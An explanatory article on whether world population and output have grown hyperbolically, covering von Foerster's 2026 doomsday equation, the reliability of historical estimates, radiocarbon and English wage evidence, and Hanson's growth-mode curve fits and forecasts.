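# Hyperbolic growth in economic history and whether new technologies could continue it

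## What hyperbolic growth is, and the doomsday date that passed in November 2026

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the growing quantity gets larger. Each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Exponential growth, which is more familiar, has a constant percentage rate and doubling time, and it never reaches infinity. Estimates of world population and output over the last ten thousand years look more hyperbolic than exponential. Growth was extremely slow among foragers, faster among farmers, and much faster again after the industrial revolution. Researchers disagree about what kind of process produced this acceleration and whether new technology could continue it.

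The best-known statement of the hyperbolic pattern describes world population rather than economic output. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They fitted a curve to 24 population estimates, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and the curve goes to infinity on the date in the title.

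### The doomsday equation and how it fared

The authors started with how crowding affects other species. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so each fly's contribution to growth falls as numbers rise, and the population levels off along an S-shaped "logistic" curve. People can communicate, so they can form coalitions against famine, disease and other hazards. The authors supposed that a larger population makes a more effective coalition, so the growth rate should rise with numbers. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), which applies the same equation to world output, explains why this differs in kind from exponential growth. If two groups each grow at 1 percent a year, their union also grows at 1 percent, so exponential growth requires no interaction between the members. A growth rate that depends on size requires people to interact,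 either by getting in each other's way or by copying each other's inventions.

The fitted curve was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The population estimates strayed from it by about 7 percent on average (as a root mean square). When t reaches 2026.87 the denominator is zero and N is infinite. The authors gave that date an error of plus or minus 5.5 years, so the exact day was never a serious claim. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the choice of day was a joke. Roodman suspects that the authors first settled on the date somewhat informally and then fitted the other constants around it.

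The formula forecast world population well for three decades. The historian Alan MacEachern, writing in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), says population began to fall behind it around 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says population was still ahead at the halfway point in 1994. The disagreement is small. The formula gives 5.6 billion people for the start of 1994, which is about the actual population, so population fell below the formula at roughly that time.

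After that the formula and the actual population diverged quickly. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, or 1.5 percent a year in 1960, 3 percent in 1993 and 14 percent at the start of 2020. In 2020 Roodman put actual population growth at about 1 percent. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk 2026) gives the matching doubling times, which are about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. For 1 January 2026 the formula gives about 205 billion people. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin 2026) cites United Nations data for the real figure, about 8.3 billion, which the formula had passed in 2004. Even moving doomsday later by the full margin of error, five and a half years, and keeping the other constants still gives about 33 billion people for November 2026.

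Part of the trouble is that the extrapolation was much longer than it looked. The paper pointed out that it extended the record by only 4 percent. It also calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The comparison is fair in calendar years, but the curve contains fewer than five doublings between the year 1 and 1958, and an unlimited number in the 69 years that remained. The formula also breaks down when extended into the past. As the paper noted, it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

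How seriously von Foerster and his coauthors meant the prediction is still disputed. The economist Javier Birchenall revisited their paper in *Science* in 2026, in "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, credits Birchenall with recovering the model's originality, early successes and eventual failure, but objects that he overlooks the joke. According to Luis Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the paper with him, the authors did not believe in a doomsday in 2026 and expected social, biological or ecological limits to intervene. He says their larger point was that past data are a poor guide to systems that adapt and regulate themselves.

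The 1960 text partly supports this. Its subtitle makes the prediction conditional on population growing as it had over the previous two millennia. Its last section proposes a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half. But the paper describes this as something people would have to build, with extraordinary difficulty, rather than a limit that would arrive on its own. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, an essay based on von Foerster's archive, leaves open how the paper was intended. Von Foerster defended it in print with apparent seriousness, and drafted a withering rebuttal to a critical letter before learning that the letter was itself a joke.

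The birth rate did fall, to slightly less than half its 1960 level according to MacEachern in Mapping Ignorance. That is close to the cut the authors wanted, but nobody built a peoplo-stat to achieve it. Cohen told Gibbs that people chose to have fewer children. A larger population therefore no longer meant faster growth, and the forecast failed. That failure doesn't change how well the model fits earlier centuries, which depends on how far one trusts the old population estimates.

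### The mathematics

Let y be the size of the thing that grows and t the time in years. Exponential growth obeys

dy/dt = s·y

Dividing both sides by y gives the continuous growth rate, the rate of growth compounded at every instant. Here it is the constant s. The doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate, is ln 2 / s, or about 0.693 / s. At a continuous rate of 1 percent a year, the doubling time is about 69 years.

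Roodman writes von Foerster's generalisation as

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

The growth rate is now s·y^B, so it depends on y. The exponent B, called the scale effect, measures how strongly the growth rate responds to size. Doubling y doubles the growth rate if B = 1 and raises it by 41 percent if B = 0.5. If B = 0, the equation reduces to exponential growth. The 1960 population curve corresponds to a B of about 1.01.

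To solve the equation, one collects the terms in y on one side and integrates, which gives y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − s·B·t, where y₀ is the starting value. Hence

y = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

If B is above zero, the expression in brackets shrinks steadily and reaches zero at the date

t_c = y₀^(−B) / (s·B)

At that moment y is infinite. The time left until then is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. For example, a quantity with B = 1 that now grows at a continuous 1 percent a year reaches infinity in 100 years.

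Suppose that y starts at 1 and initially grows at a continuous rate of 1 percent a year. The table shows how many years each successive doubling takes.

| Doubling | B = 0 (exponential) | B = 0.5 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 69.3 | 58.6 | 50 |
| 2 to 4 | 69.3 | 41.4 | 25 |
| 4 to 8 | 69.3 | 29.3 | 12.5 |
| 8 to 16 | 69.3 | 20.7 | 6.3 |
| 16 to 32 | 69.3 | 14.6 | 3.1 |
| Years until y = 32 | 347 | 165 | 97 |
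| Years until infinity | never | 200 | 100 |

Each doubling on a hyperbolic path takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, which is half when B = 1 and about 71 percent when B = 0.5. If B = 1 and the first doubling takes 50 years, the next two take 25 and 12.5 years, and the total never exceeds 100 years, so an endless series of doublings fits into a finite time. Most of the growth comes very late. In this example, the quantity has only doubled after 50 years and is only eight times its starting size with 12.5 years left.

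No real population or economy can be infinite, so a hyperbola with B above zero must stop fitting the data before its doomsday date. It can still describe a long stretch of history accurately, just as a straight line can describe a short piece of a curve.

### World output and its present growth

The relevant measure of the economy is gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services produced in the world in a year. Roodman notes that GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings may have taken millennia.

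News reports give growth as an annual percentage, while growth models mostly use continuous rates. The two figures are nearly the same when growth is slow but differ widely when it is fast.

| Annual growth | Continuous rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 0.030 | 23.4 years |
| 10 percent | 0.095 | 7.3 years |
| 30 percent | 0.262 | 2.6 years |
| 100 percent | 0.693 | 1 year |
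| 1,000 percent | 2.398 | 3.5 months |

Growth of 1,000 percent in a year means output ends the year at eleven times its starting level. "Explosive growth" means annual growth in gross world product of 30 percent or more.

The world economy is near the top line of this table. The latest of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) main growth estimates are in its October *World Economic Outlook* (2026). According to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), the IMF puts growth at 3.5 percent in 2025 and forecasts 3.1 percent for 2026, up from the 3.0 percent it expected in July. *IMF上调2026年世界经济增长预期至3.1%* (Geng and Liu, 2026), a dispatch from China's Xinhua news agency, gives the IMF's forecast for 2027 as 3.4 percent. The IMF attributes the 2026 figure to heavy investment in artificial intelligence, which has lifted some economies, roughly offset by the conflict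 in the Middle East, which has held back others. At 3.1 percent a year, GWP doubles in a little under 23 years.

These rates are lower than a continuing hyperbola would produce. GWP doubled in the 19 years to 2019. With B = 1, the next doubling would take nine and a half years, with growth averaging about 7.6 percent a year. With B = 0.5, it would take a little over 13 years, at about 5.3 percent. Output at present behaves more like an exponential than a hyperbola with either exponent, but a few years of data are not enough to settle a question about millennia, and war and energy prices have depressed the 2026 figure.

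### Two descriptions of one record

A series of growth modes, like a hyperbola, can fit a long acceleration. Each mode is a long period of roughly constant exponential growth, much faster than the one before. On this reading, foraging, farming and industry each had a characteristic doubling time, and the growth rate changed mainly in the transitions between them. Using similar data, the economist Robin Hanson modelled GWP as a sum of such exponentials, while Roodman fitted a single hyperbolic process with random shocks.

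The example with B = 1 shows how two such different accounts can fit the same data. If the only surviving estimates of y were 1, 2, 4 and 8, for years 0, 50, 75 and 87.5, a smooth hyperbola would pass through all four points. So would a path that grew at a constant 1.4 percent a year for the first 50 years, 2.8 percent for the next 25, and 5.5 percent for the last 12.5. Only estimates for the years in between could distinguish the two paths, and good estimates of that kind are scarce for most of human history.

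If growth is hyperbolic, a larger economy should by itself bring faster growth, and two centuries of fairly steady growth in the richest countries are an anomaly that needs explaining. If growth comes in modes, we should expect steady growth within each mode. The next acceleration would then depend on a new way of producing things, and the economy's present size would be a poor guide to when it will come.

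The first open question is therefore whether the historical record contains distinct regimes at all, and the answer depends on the quality of the data and the statistical fits. The second is whether information technology has already started a new regime. If it has, there should be a lasting rise in the growth of productivity or output, and not only better computers. The third is whether physical production, meaning the quantity of machines, buildings, materials and energy that an economy turns out, could grow by more than 100 percent a year. It would then double in less than a year, compared with nearly 23 years for GWP today. History can only suggest an answer to this third question, because a curve fitted to the past contains no information about how fast a factory can build another factory.

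## How output before 1800 is estimated, and how far the estimates can be trusted

Modern censuses began only in the late eighteenth century, so every figure for world output before 1800 is a reconstruction. Researchers multiply estimated population by estimated average income. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background note to the book *What We Owe the Future*, found two long-run series that use something close to best practice. One is by the economist Brad De Long, and the other continues the work of the late economic historian Angus Maddison. The two series overlap a good deal, since De Long began with Maddison's income figures for recent centuries and both take most of their ancient population figures from the same book.

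### Building a series a million years long

The population figures for the earliest dates come from the ecologist Edward Deevey, who in 1960 estimated that there were 125,000 humans in 1 million BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. Such figures are a guess at population density multiplied by a guess at inhabited area. For 300,000 BCE, according to Roodman, the guesses were 0.012 people per square kilometre and 85 million square kilometres.

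Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, discarded these numbers as forty-year-old speculation. He replaced them with population estimates of about 10,000 in 2 million BCE, from genetic work by John Hawks and colleagues, and half a million around 750,000 BCE, from the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss. Roodman doubts that either is an improvement. The genetic evidence concerns the breeding population that living people descend from, which may have been a small part of all the humans then alive. Weiss's half million looks like an arithmetic error, because his stated density and area multiply to 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained an error.

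The choice hardly affects average growth over such long periods. Deevey's figures imply that the population doubled about every 206,000 years, and Hanson's about every 230,000. But Weiss's figures, with the arithmetic corrected, imply that the population more than halved between 750,000 and 10,000 BCE.

The usual source for world population since 10,000 BCE is the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The population totals below are theirs, as reported in De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (1998, reprinted by Equitable Growth in 2014) and *Historical Estimates of World Population*, which compares published estimates. The growth rates are calculated from these totals.

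| Period | Population (millions) | Average growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–4000 BCE | 4 to 7 | 0.009 percent | 7,400 years |
| 4000–1000 BCE | 7 to 50 | 0.066 percent | 1,060 years |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 50 to 170 | 0.12 percent | 570 years |
| 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.044 percent | 1,560 years |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.094 percent | 730 years |
| 1500–1750 | 425 to 720 | 0.21 percent | 330 years |
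| 1750–1850 | 720 to 1,200 | 0.51 percent | 140 years |

Income per head is harder to estimate. When De Long wrote, Maddison's world estimates went back only to 1820. De Long noticed that from the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with $1,165 of extra income per head (in 1990 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries). He read this as a Malthusian relationship, in which better-fed people raise more surviving children, and used it to infer earlier incomes from population growth. He acknowledged that he was doing this for lack of data, writing that "we can make data up out of thin air". Population grew by about 0.07 percent a year between 5000 BCE and 1345, which by this method puts average income only about $82 above the level at which population would stand still.

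De Long's rule raises income per person wherever population growth speeds up, so a single guess about population accelerates estimated output twice, once through population and again through income. Roodman objects that De Long measured the relationship in the period when the world was escaping from Malthusian conditions, then applied it to the millennia when those conditions held. The rule also fits poorly with the estimates for earlier periods that Maddison later published. In Maddison's estimates, income falls from $467 in the year 1 to $453 in 1000, then rises to $566 by 1500. De Long's rule gives a rise from $404 to $494 over the first thousand years and a slight rise after that.

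De Long's preferred series also multiplies total growth since 1800 by four to allow for new kinds of goods. He estimated that about three-quarters of spending in the 1990s went on things that did not exist in 1800. The adjustment adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth after 1800 but nothing before. Roodman leaves it out because the quality and variety of goods also improved between 800 and 1800, by an unknown amount. Hanson used De Long's preferred series, so the data behind his growth modes include this boost to industrial-era growth, whose size De Long called somewhat arbitrary.

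For his own series, Roodman uses Maddison's income figures for the years 1 and 1000 and from 1500 onwards, and assumes a subsistence income of $400 a year per person for 10,000 BCE and earlier. With four million people, that gives a gross world product of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE. For dates in between, he assumes that income rose in step with population.

### How many independent facts the series contains

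Hanson fitted his curves to 54 data points, and Roodman's preferred sample has 36, all since 10,000 BCE. Before 1820, Roodman's figures for income per person come mainly from five world estimates by Maddison and the assumed $400. Between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, output is population multiplied by an income per person that rises slowly from $400 to $467, so any acceleration of output in that period comes from the population estimates.

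Interpolation also removes historical events from the data. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death because the survivors had more land each. Roodman points out that in his series, average world income falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400 because population fell. He avoids another database, HYDE, partly because it fills gaps between old estimates at even intervals, and a statistical model would treat the filled-in values as if they were evidence.

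Maddison's figures for early dates rely heavily on assumptions. According to De Long, Maddison assumed in one of his methods that income stayed constant in Asia and Africa from 1500 to 1820 and grew by 0.2 percent a year in western Europe. Emanuele Felice later reported, in Equitable Growth's *The Challenges of Updating the Contours of the World Economy*, that European income in 1500 was probably above $1,000, compared with Maddison's estimate of $771. The higher figure implies faster growth before 1500 and slower growth from 1500 to 1800, so the rise in income before industrialization looks more gradual.

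Skeletons provide a partial check on these estimates. De Long cites research finding that men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches tall, against 69 today, with no consistent trend between the start of farming and the start of industry. Height reflects childhood nutrition, so this supports a long period of nearly constant poverty. But the foragers who lived just before farming were also about 69 inches tall. If they were better fed than the farmers who followed, income per head fell as farming spread, and output grew less than population did. Estimates that assume an income of $400 for every forager would miss this fall.

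Many researchers have revised the population half of the series, but few have added evidence. Published world totals rarely differ by more than 30 percent where they overlap, which Roodman attributes to authors copying and adjusting one another. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, takes this agreement as a sign that data since the year 1 are exceptionally good. The history of the estimates supports Roodman's explanation. Caldwell and Schindlmayr (2002), in *Historical Population Estimates*, trace the consensus largely to Walter Willcox, even for the better-documented centuries after 1650. Willcox was keen to show that seventeenth-century population growth reflected the expansion of Europe.

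Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, checked the sources of the population figures in McEvedy and Jones's atlas. He concludes that the figures for most countries before 1500 are little more than guesses. The atlas gives Burma's population back to 400 BCE, although the evidence is a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871. It gives Afghanistan half the population of Iran at every date before 1900, and it uses the same growth figure for 35 percent of countries over the first millennium. Errors that countries share do not cancel when the figures are added up to a world total, as errors in separate guesses partly would.

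A more serious problem for the present question is that McEvedy and Jones chose some totals to fit the shape of the curve. They defended their low figure for the year 1, 170 million, by saying that it fitted better on the exponentially rising curve that, in their view, everyone accepted. Their figure implies that population grew 56 percent over the next thousand years. Replacing it with the 255 million of the French demographer Jean-Noël Biraben, while keeping the same total for 1000, reduces that growth to 4 percent. The demographer John Durand's range of 270 to 330 million would imply a decline. Whether population grew slowly or not at all in the first millennium therefore depends on a figure that McEvedy and Jones picked partly to make growth look regular.

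### Radiocarbon dates

Archaeologists can estimate population growth without these totals. Larger populations leave more charcoal, bone and other organic remains, so the number of radiocarbon dates from a period is a rough guide to how many people lived then. Each date is a spread of possible years, so researchers add up the spreads for thousands of samples and correct for the loss of older material. The resulting curve tracks relative population, and its slope gives the growth rate.

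Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (2016), estimated population growth from 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago the population grew by 0.041 ± 0.003 percent a year, doubling about every 1,700 years. Within the margins of error, this matched published rates for Europe, where societies of the period were farming or starting to farm. They concluded that farming did not raise long-run growth, which was governed by something common to the whole species, such as global climate or human biology.

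If so, the standard account misdates one of the jumps in growth. McEvedy and Jones's totals imply that population grew by 0.009 percent a year before 4000 BCE and about seven times as fast over the next three millennia. The foragers whose growth was estimated from radiocarbon dates had no farming, yet their numbers grew at more than four times the pre-4000 BCE rate. That was also more than a hundred times the average rate that Deevey's figures imply for the million years before. The acceleration may therefore have come with the warmer, steadier climate after the last ice age.

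Zahid and his coauthors compared their result with an earlier set of world population estimates that is not based on radiocarbon and also shows growth of about 0.04 percent a year between 12,000 and 2,000 years ago. This support is weaker than it seems. Those estimates come from the group behind HYDE, which, as Guinnane notes, draws on McEvedy and Jones. The rise from 4 million to 170 million people over ten thousand years averages 0.037 percent a year, but that average combines very slow early growth with much faster later growth, and the radiocarbon studies find no such acceleration.

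It is also unclear what the slope measures. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* (Tallavaara and Jørgensen, 2020) points out that forager populations observed in the last century often grew by 1 to 2 percent a year. At 1 percent, 100 people become billions in under 2,000 years, so long-run growth of 0.04 percent must average over booms and crashes. Tallavaara and Jørgensen simulated a population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years, sampled 5,000 dates from it and applied the standard method. The resulting curve followed the average population but did not show the cycles. They think long-run radiocarbon rates for foragers track how much food the environment could supply. Foragers in Wyoming and farmers in Europe could therefore show the same slope for different reasons.

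Another bias makes an effect of farming harder to detect. The method normally gives every occupied site the same weight. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (2014) notes that forager groups were probably smaller than the farming communities that replaced them, so a count of sites would understate the rise in population.

Closer studies do find that population rose when farming arrived and then fell. In the central Mediterranean, population began rising about 8,100 years ago, peaked some 600 years later and then went into a long decline, according to *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023). *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* (2023) describes the same sequence in most European regions, with the decline starting within a few hundred years. Yet *Amplitude of travelling front as inferred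 from 14C* (2017), which pooled data from Europe and the Near East, found steady growth of about 0.04 percent a year and no lasting break from the forager trend, apart from a bulge during the five centuries in which farming spread.

These results are compatible, because a boom can raise the level of population without changing its later growth rate. For example, a population that triples over 400 years, growing 0.27 percent a year, and otherwise grows 0.04 percent a year will average only 0.06 percent a year over 5,000 years. On this evidence, farming seems to have raised population in a series of local steps, thousands of years apart in different places. There is weaker support for a lasting increase in the growth rate, although radiocarbon curves are too coarse to rule out a modest one.

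### Wages and productivity in England

For the industrial transition there are written records, and England's are among the longest. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used them to estimate total factor productivity (TFP), meaning output per combined unit of inputs such as labour and capital, from 1250 to 1870. Their method needs only wages and population. With a fixed amount of land, each extra worker adds less than the last, so a larger population lowers wages unless productivity rises. In the simplest version of the model,

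w = φ + a − α·l

where w, a and l are the logarithms of the real wage, productivity and the number of workers, and φ is a constant. The Black Death gives α, because it killed so many people that changes in productivity over the same years hardly matter. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives α = 0.70. At that value, halving the population raises wages by 62 percent with no change in productivity at all.

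England's population fall by half between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. Then population recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so productivity cannot have grown much in between. After that, wages and population began to rise together. The estimated growth of productivity per decade depends on what else the model includes.

| Version of the model | Before 1600 | 1600 to 1810 | After 1810 |
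|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0 | 4 percent | 19 percent |
| With capital | 0 | 3 percent | 16 percent |
| With capital, and land mattering less after 1760 | 0 | 2 percent | 5 percent |

Bouscasse and his coauthors prefer the last row. Coal and steam made the supply of energy independent of land, and when the model allows for this, much of the jump in productivity growth after 1810 disappears. Output still grew much faster than before, but the model attributes more of the increase to this change and less to productivity. Even at the faster rate of 5 percent a decade, productivity takes about 140 years to double.

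The model allows growth to change exactly twice and fixes the second change in advance, so it could hardly have produced anything other than the two apparent steps, around 1600 and 1810. In the simplest version, average growth rises slightly within the middle period, from 3.2 percent a decade in 1600–1640 to 4.5 percent in 1680–1810, so the acceleration could have been gradual. The date of the first step is also uncertain. The most likely decade is the 1600s, but the probability that the step came before 1640 is only 60 percent.

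The English data also cannot distinguish zero growth from the very slow growth that a hyperbola implies for the Middle Ages. Applying the same model to world population estimates for 1200 to 1500 suggests productivity growth of 0.4 percent a decade. Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge that this is well within their margin of error.

Other economic historians read the English record differently. Gregory Clark's productivity series is no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, while Bouscasse and his coauthors find that productivity rose 96 percent between 1500 and 1850. They attribute part of the gap to an error in the 2010 version of Clark's series that creates a false drop around 1540. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues find slow, steady growth in British output per person from 1270 onwards. Since specialists disagree this much about one of the world's best-documented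 economies, the details of a smooth curve for the whole world before 1800 deserve little confidence.

### Bursts that faded

The historian Jack Goldstone uses the word "efflorescence" for a period when a preindustrial economy grew and flourished for generations and then stopped accelerating. A standard example is Song China (960–1279), where rice farming, iron production, trade and the use of paper money expanded. People living through the early stages of such a burst would have trouble telling it from the start of a new growth mode.

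The English model suggests how a burst could last so long. Malthusian pressure is weak, because doubling real incomes raises population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade. After a plague, population needed more than a century to make up half the loss. A few centuries of modest productivity growth could therefore raise wages to several times their earlier level, and wages would take centuries to fall back after the growth stopped. So two hundred years of high incomes in one place are not enough to show that growth had permanently accelerated.

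World series are badly suited to detecting such episodes. Maddison has only one world income figure between the years 1 and 1500, for the year 1000, so a rise and fall in Chinese incomes under the Song could leave almost no trace. Some larger swings are visible, such as the drop of almost two-thirds in population growth after the year 1 in the table above. Hanson found that his curves missed fluctuations lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years.

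Radiocarbon dates show the same unevenness further back. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* (2024) finds cycles of growth lasting several centuries on all six inhabited continents between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, often coinciding with changes in the sun's activity. *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* puts more weight on human activity, attributing repeated waves of faster growth to population and technology reinforcing each other. It treats industrial growth as another such wave, powered by fossil fuels. Dates alone can't show whether climate or technology was responsible, but under either account, steady growth within the farming era looks like an average over many rises and falls.

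### What the record can settle

Large errors in the estimates make little difference to average growth over very long periods. Published estimates of world population range from 1 to 10 million for 10,000 BCE and from 170 to 400 million for the year 1. The most extreme combinations give average growth of 0.028 and 0.060 percent a year. Since 1950, world population has grown by about 1.6 percent a year, more than 25 times the higher of those rates. No plausible correction to the ancient figures would close that gap, or the gap between growth in the farming era and growth in the hundreds of thousands of years before it.

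The estimates are less reliable for the shape of each transition. The U.S. Census Bureau's comparison of historical estimates lists world population totals from 629 to 961 million for 1750, and from 1,128 to 1,402 million for 1850. Pairing the highest 1750 figure with the lowest 1850 figure gives growth of 0.16 percent a year over the first century of industry, while the opposite pairing gives 0.80 percent. This range exaggerates the uncertainty, since no compiler proposes either pair of figures, but a much smaller error would move the estimated date of the acceleration by decades.

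The estimated timing of population growth after farming began depends on which figure is used for 5000 BCE. Most compilers put world population at that date at about 5 million, but one, Kenneth Blaxter, puts it at about 40 million. With the usual figure, population barely grew between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, then increased tenfold by 1000 BCE. Blaxter's figure places the tenfold increase before 5000 BCE, after which growth almost stopped for four thousand years.

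## Curve fits: one hyperbola or a sequence of exponentials

Hanson's growth modes and Roodman's hyperbola with random shocks both fit the historical estimates closely, but they imply different growth for the present. Growth since the models were fitted is therefore a better test of them than how closely they match the earlier data.

### Adding exponentials together

Hanson circulated a first version of his paper in 1998 and revised it at least twice in 2000. The figures below come from the version of May 2000, and those from other versions carry their own dates. His simplest model adds up four exponentials:

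Y(t) = c₁·2^(t/T₁) + c₂·2^(t/T₂) + c₃·2^(t/T₃) + c₄·2^(t/T₄)

Here Y is world output, each T is the doubling time of one mode, and each c sets that mode's starting size. The faster modes start so small that they make no difference for most of history. Eventually each one overtakes the slower mode before it, and total growth settles near the new rate. This fit has an average error of 1.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004.

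One of the four terms has a doubling time of 58 years and corresponds to no obvious historical era. Hanson thinks it is there only because the industrial transition was slower than a sum of two exponentials allows, and the fit is visibly worse without it. He therefore tried a formula with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which economists use for inputs that can partly replace each other. It combines two quantities x and y as

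C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a = 1, this is an ordinary sum. A larger a makes the switch from one mode to the next sharper, and a smaller positive a makes it more gradual. The reason becomes clear on differentiating. If x grows at the continuous rate g_x and y at g_y, then

growth rate of C = (x^a·g_x + y^a·g_y) / (x^a + y^a)

This is a weighted average of the two rates, and the weight shifts to the newer, faster mode as that mode grows. The newer mode's weight takes ln 81 / (a·(g_y − g_x)) years to rise from 10 to 90 percent. Hanson's fitted values give about 2,400 years for farming (a = 2.4) and 430 years for industry (a = 0.094). That is less than three of farming's doubling times, but nearly 70 of industry's. Hanson's explanation is that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming.

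| Model and mode | Doubling time | Largest part of output from | Speed relative to previous mode | Growth of output due to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: foraging | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 148 times | 420-fold |
| Sum: farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 267 times | 180-fold |
| Sum: unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 15 times | 9-fold |
| Sum: industry | 15 years | 1903 | 4 times | over 79-fold |
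| CES: foraging | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 152 times | 480-fold |
| CES: farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 246 times | 190-fold |
| CES: industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times | over 590-fold |

The ratios in the last two columns follow from Hanson's doubling times and his counts of doublings. For foraging, the "previous mode" is the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years after animals became common in the fossil record. Both models have eight adjustable constants. Hanson prefers the CES version, which has an average error of 1.7 percent and a total squared error 8.5 percent smaller than the sum's.

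Hanson interprets a new mode as a fast-growing sector inside the old economy. Most such sectors slow down once they are limited by the size of the whole economy, but very occasionally one transforms the economy and sets its growth rate. If so, something should have been growing at the industrial rate long before the economy did. Hanson suggests science, because the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since roughly 1750, when world output took about a century to double. He calls this weak evidence. Other measures of science give different doubling times, such as 20 years for important discoveries and 10 for the number of American engineers, so it is easy to find a match with one mode or another.

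### The forecast of a doubling time in weeks

Hanson forecasts the next mode by assuming that it will resemble earlier ones in how much faster it is than its predecessor and in how much the economy grows before it arrives. In the CES model, the three known speed-ups are factors of 144, 152 and 246. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of them gives new doubling times of 2.3, 2.1 and 1.3 weeks. The sum of four exponentials gives a much wider range, from about 18 days to four years.

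The arrival date is less certain. If the industrial mode raised output by as much as one of the two earlier economic modes did, its successor should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Using growth in brain size instead gives 2072. Hanson gets 2067, 2075 or 2120 if he counts only growth while a mode is dominant. The sum of exponentials gives 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162. In his illustration, a mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks first has a noticeable effect in 2041, and by 2047 output has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

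Hanson's later versions predicted a faster growth mode but claimed less strongly that it would arrive. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), which announced the first draft, predicted a new mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In May 2000 he concluded that the world economy would "likely see a very dramatic change" within a century, with a doubling time of perhaps two weeks. A substantially revised version followed in October. In the later abstract, Hanson gives a doubling time measured in days but writes that history only "weakly suggests" such a mode. The later conclusion, quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, gives a doubling time of "roughly two weeks or less" and replaces "will likely see" with "could see".

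### Problems with the growth modes

Comparing average errors of 1.8 and 10 percent is not quite fair, because Hanson's models have eight adjustable constants and a hyperbola has at most three. The extra constants alone cannot explain the difference. With 54 independent data points, five extra constants would remove about a tenth of the squared error by chance, and here it falls by about 97 percent. But the points are far from independent, because most of the early ones come from a few population guesses, which their compilers partly smoothed. Published population totals also differ by up to 30 percent, so a curve with an average error of 1.8 percent fits one compiler's series more precisely than the true values are known.

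The hyperbola in this comparison also has no random shocks. A plague could push a real economy with a scale effect below the curve for centuries, and a least-squares fit would treat each later deviation as a separate error in the model.

Hanson tested his models by refitting them to data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century. World output grew 37-fold over the century. The sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth, but the CES model, which he prefers, predicted only 22-fold. The CES model estimated industry's doubling time at 6.4 years, almost the same as the later estimate, but it predicted that industry would become dominant in 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concludes that the models estimate growth rates more reliably than timing. The exercise tests whether a growth mode already under way will continue, but it can't show whether a new one will appear.

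The years since 2000 offer a second test. By the formula above, the CES model implies 2.7-fold growth between 2000 and 2019, and the sum of exponentials implies 2.4-fold. In Roodman's data, output doubled. Hanson's data include De Long's allowance for new goods, and continuing that allowance at the same pace raises actual growth to about 2.3-fold. The sum of exponentials is again close, and the CES model is again further off, this time too high.

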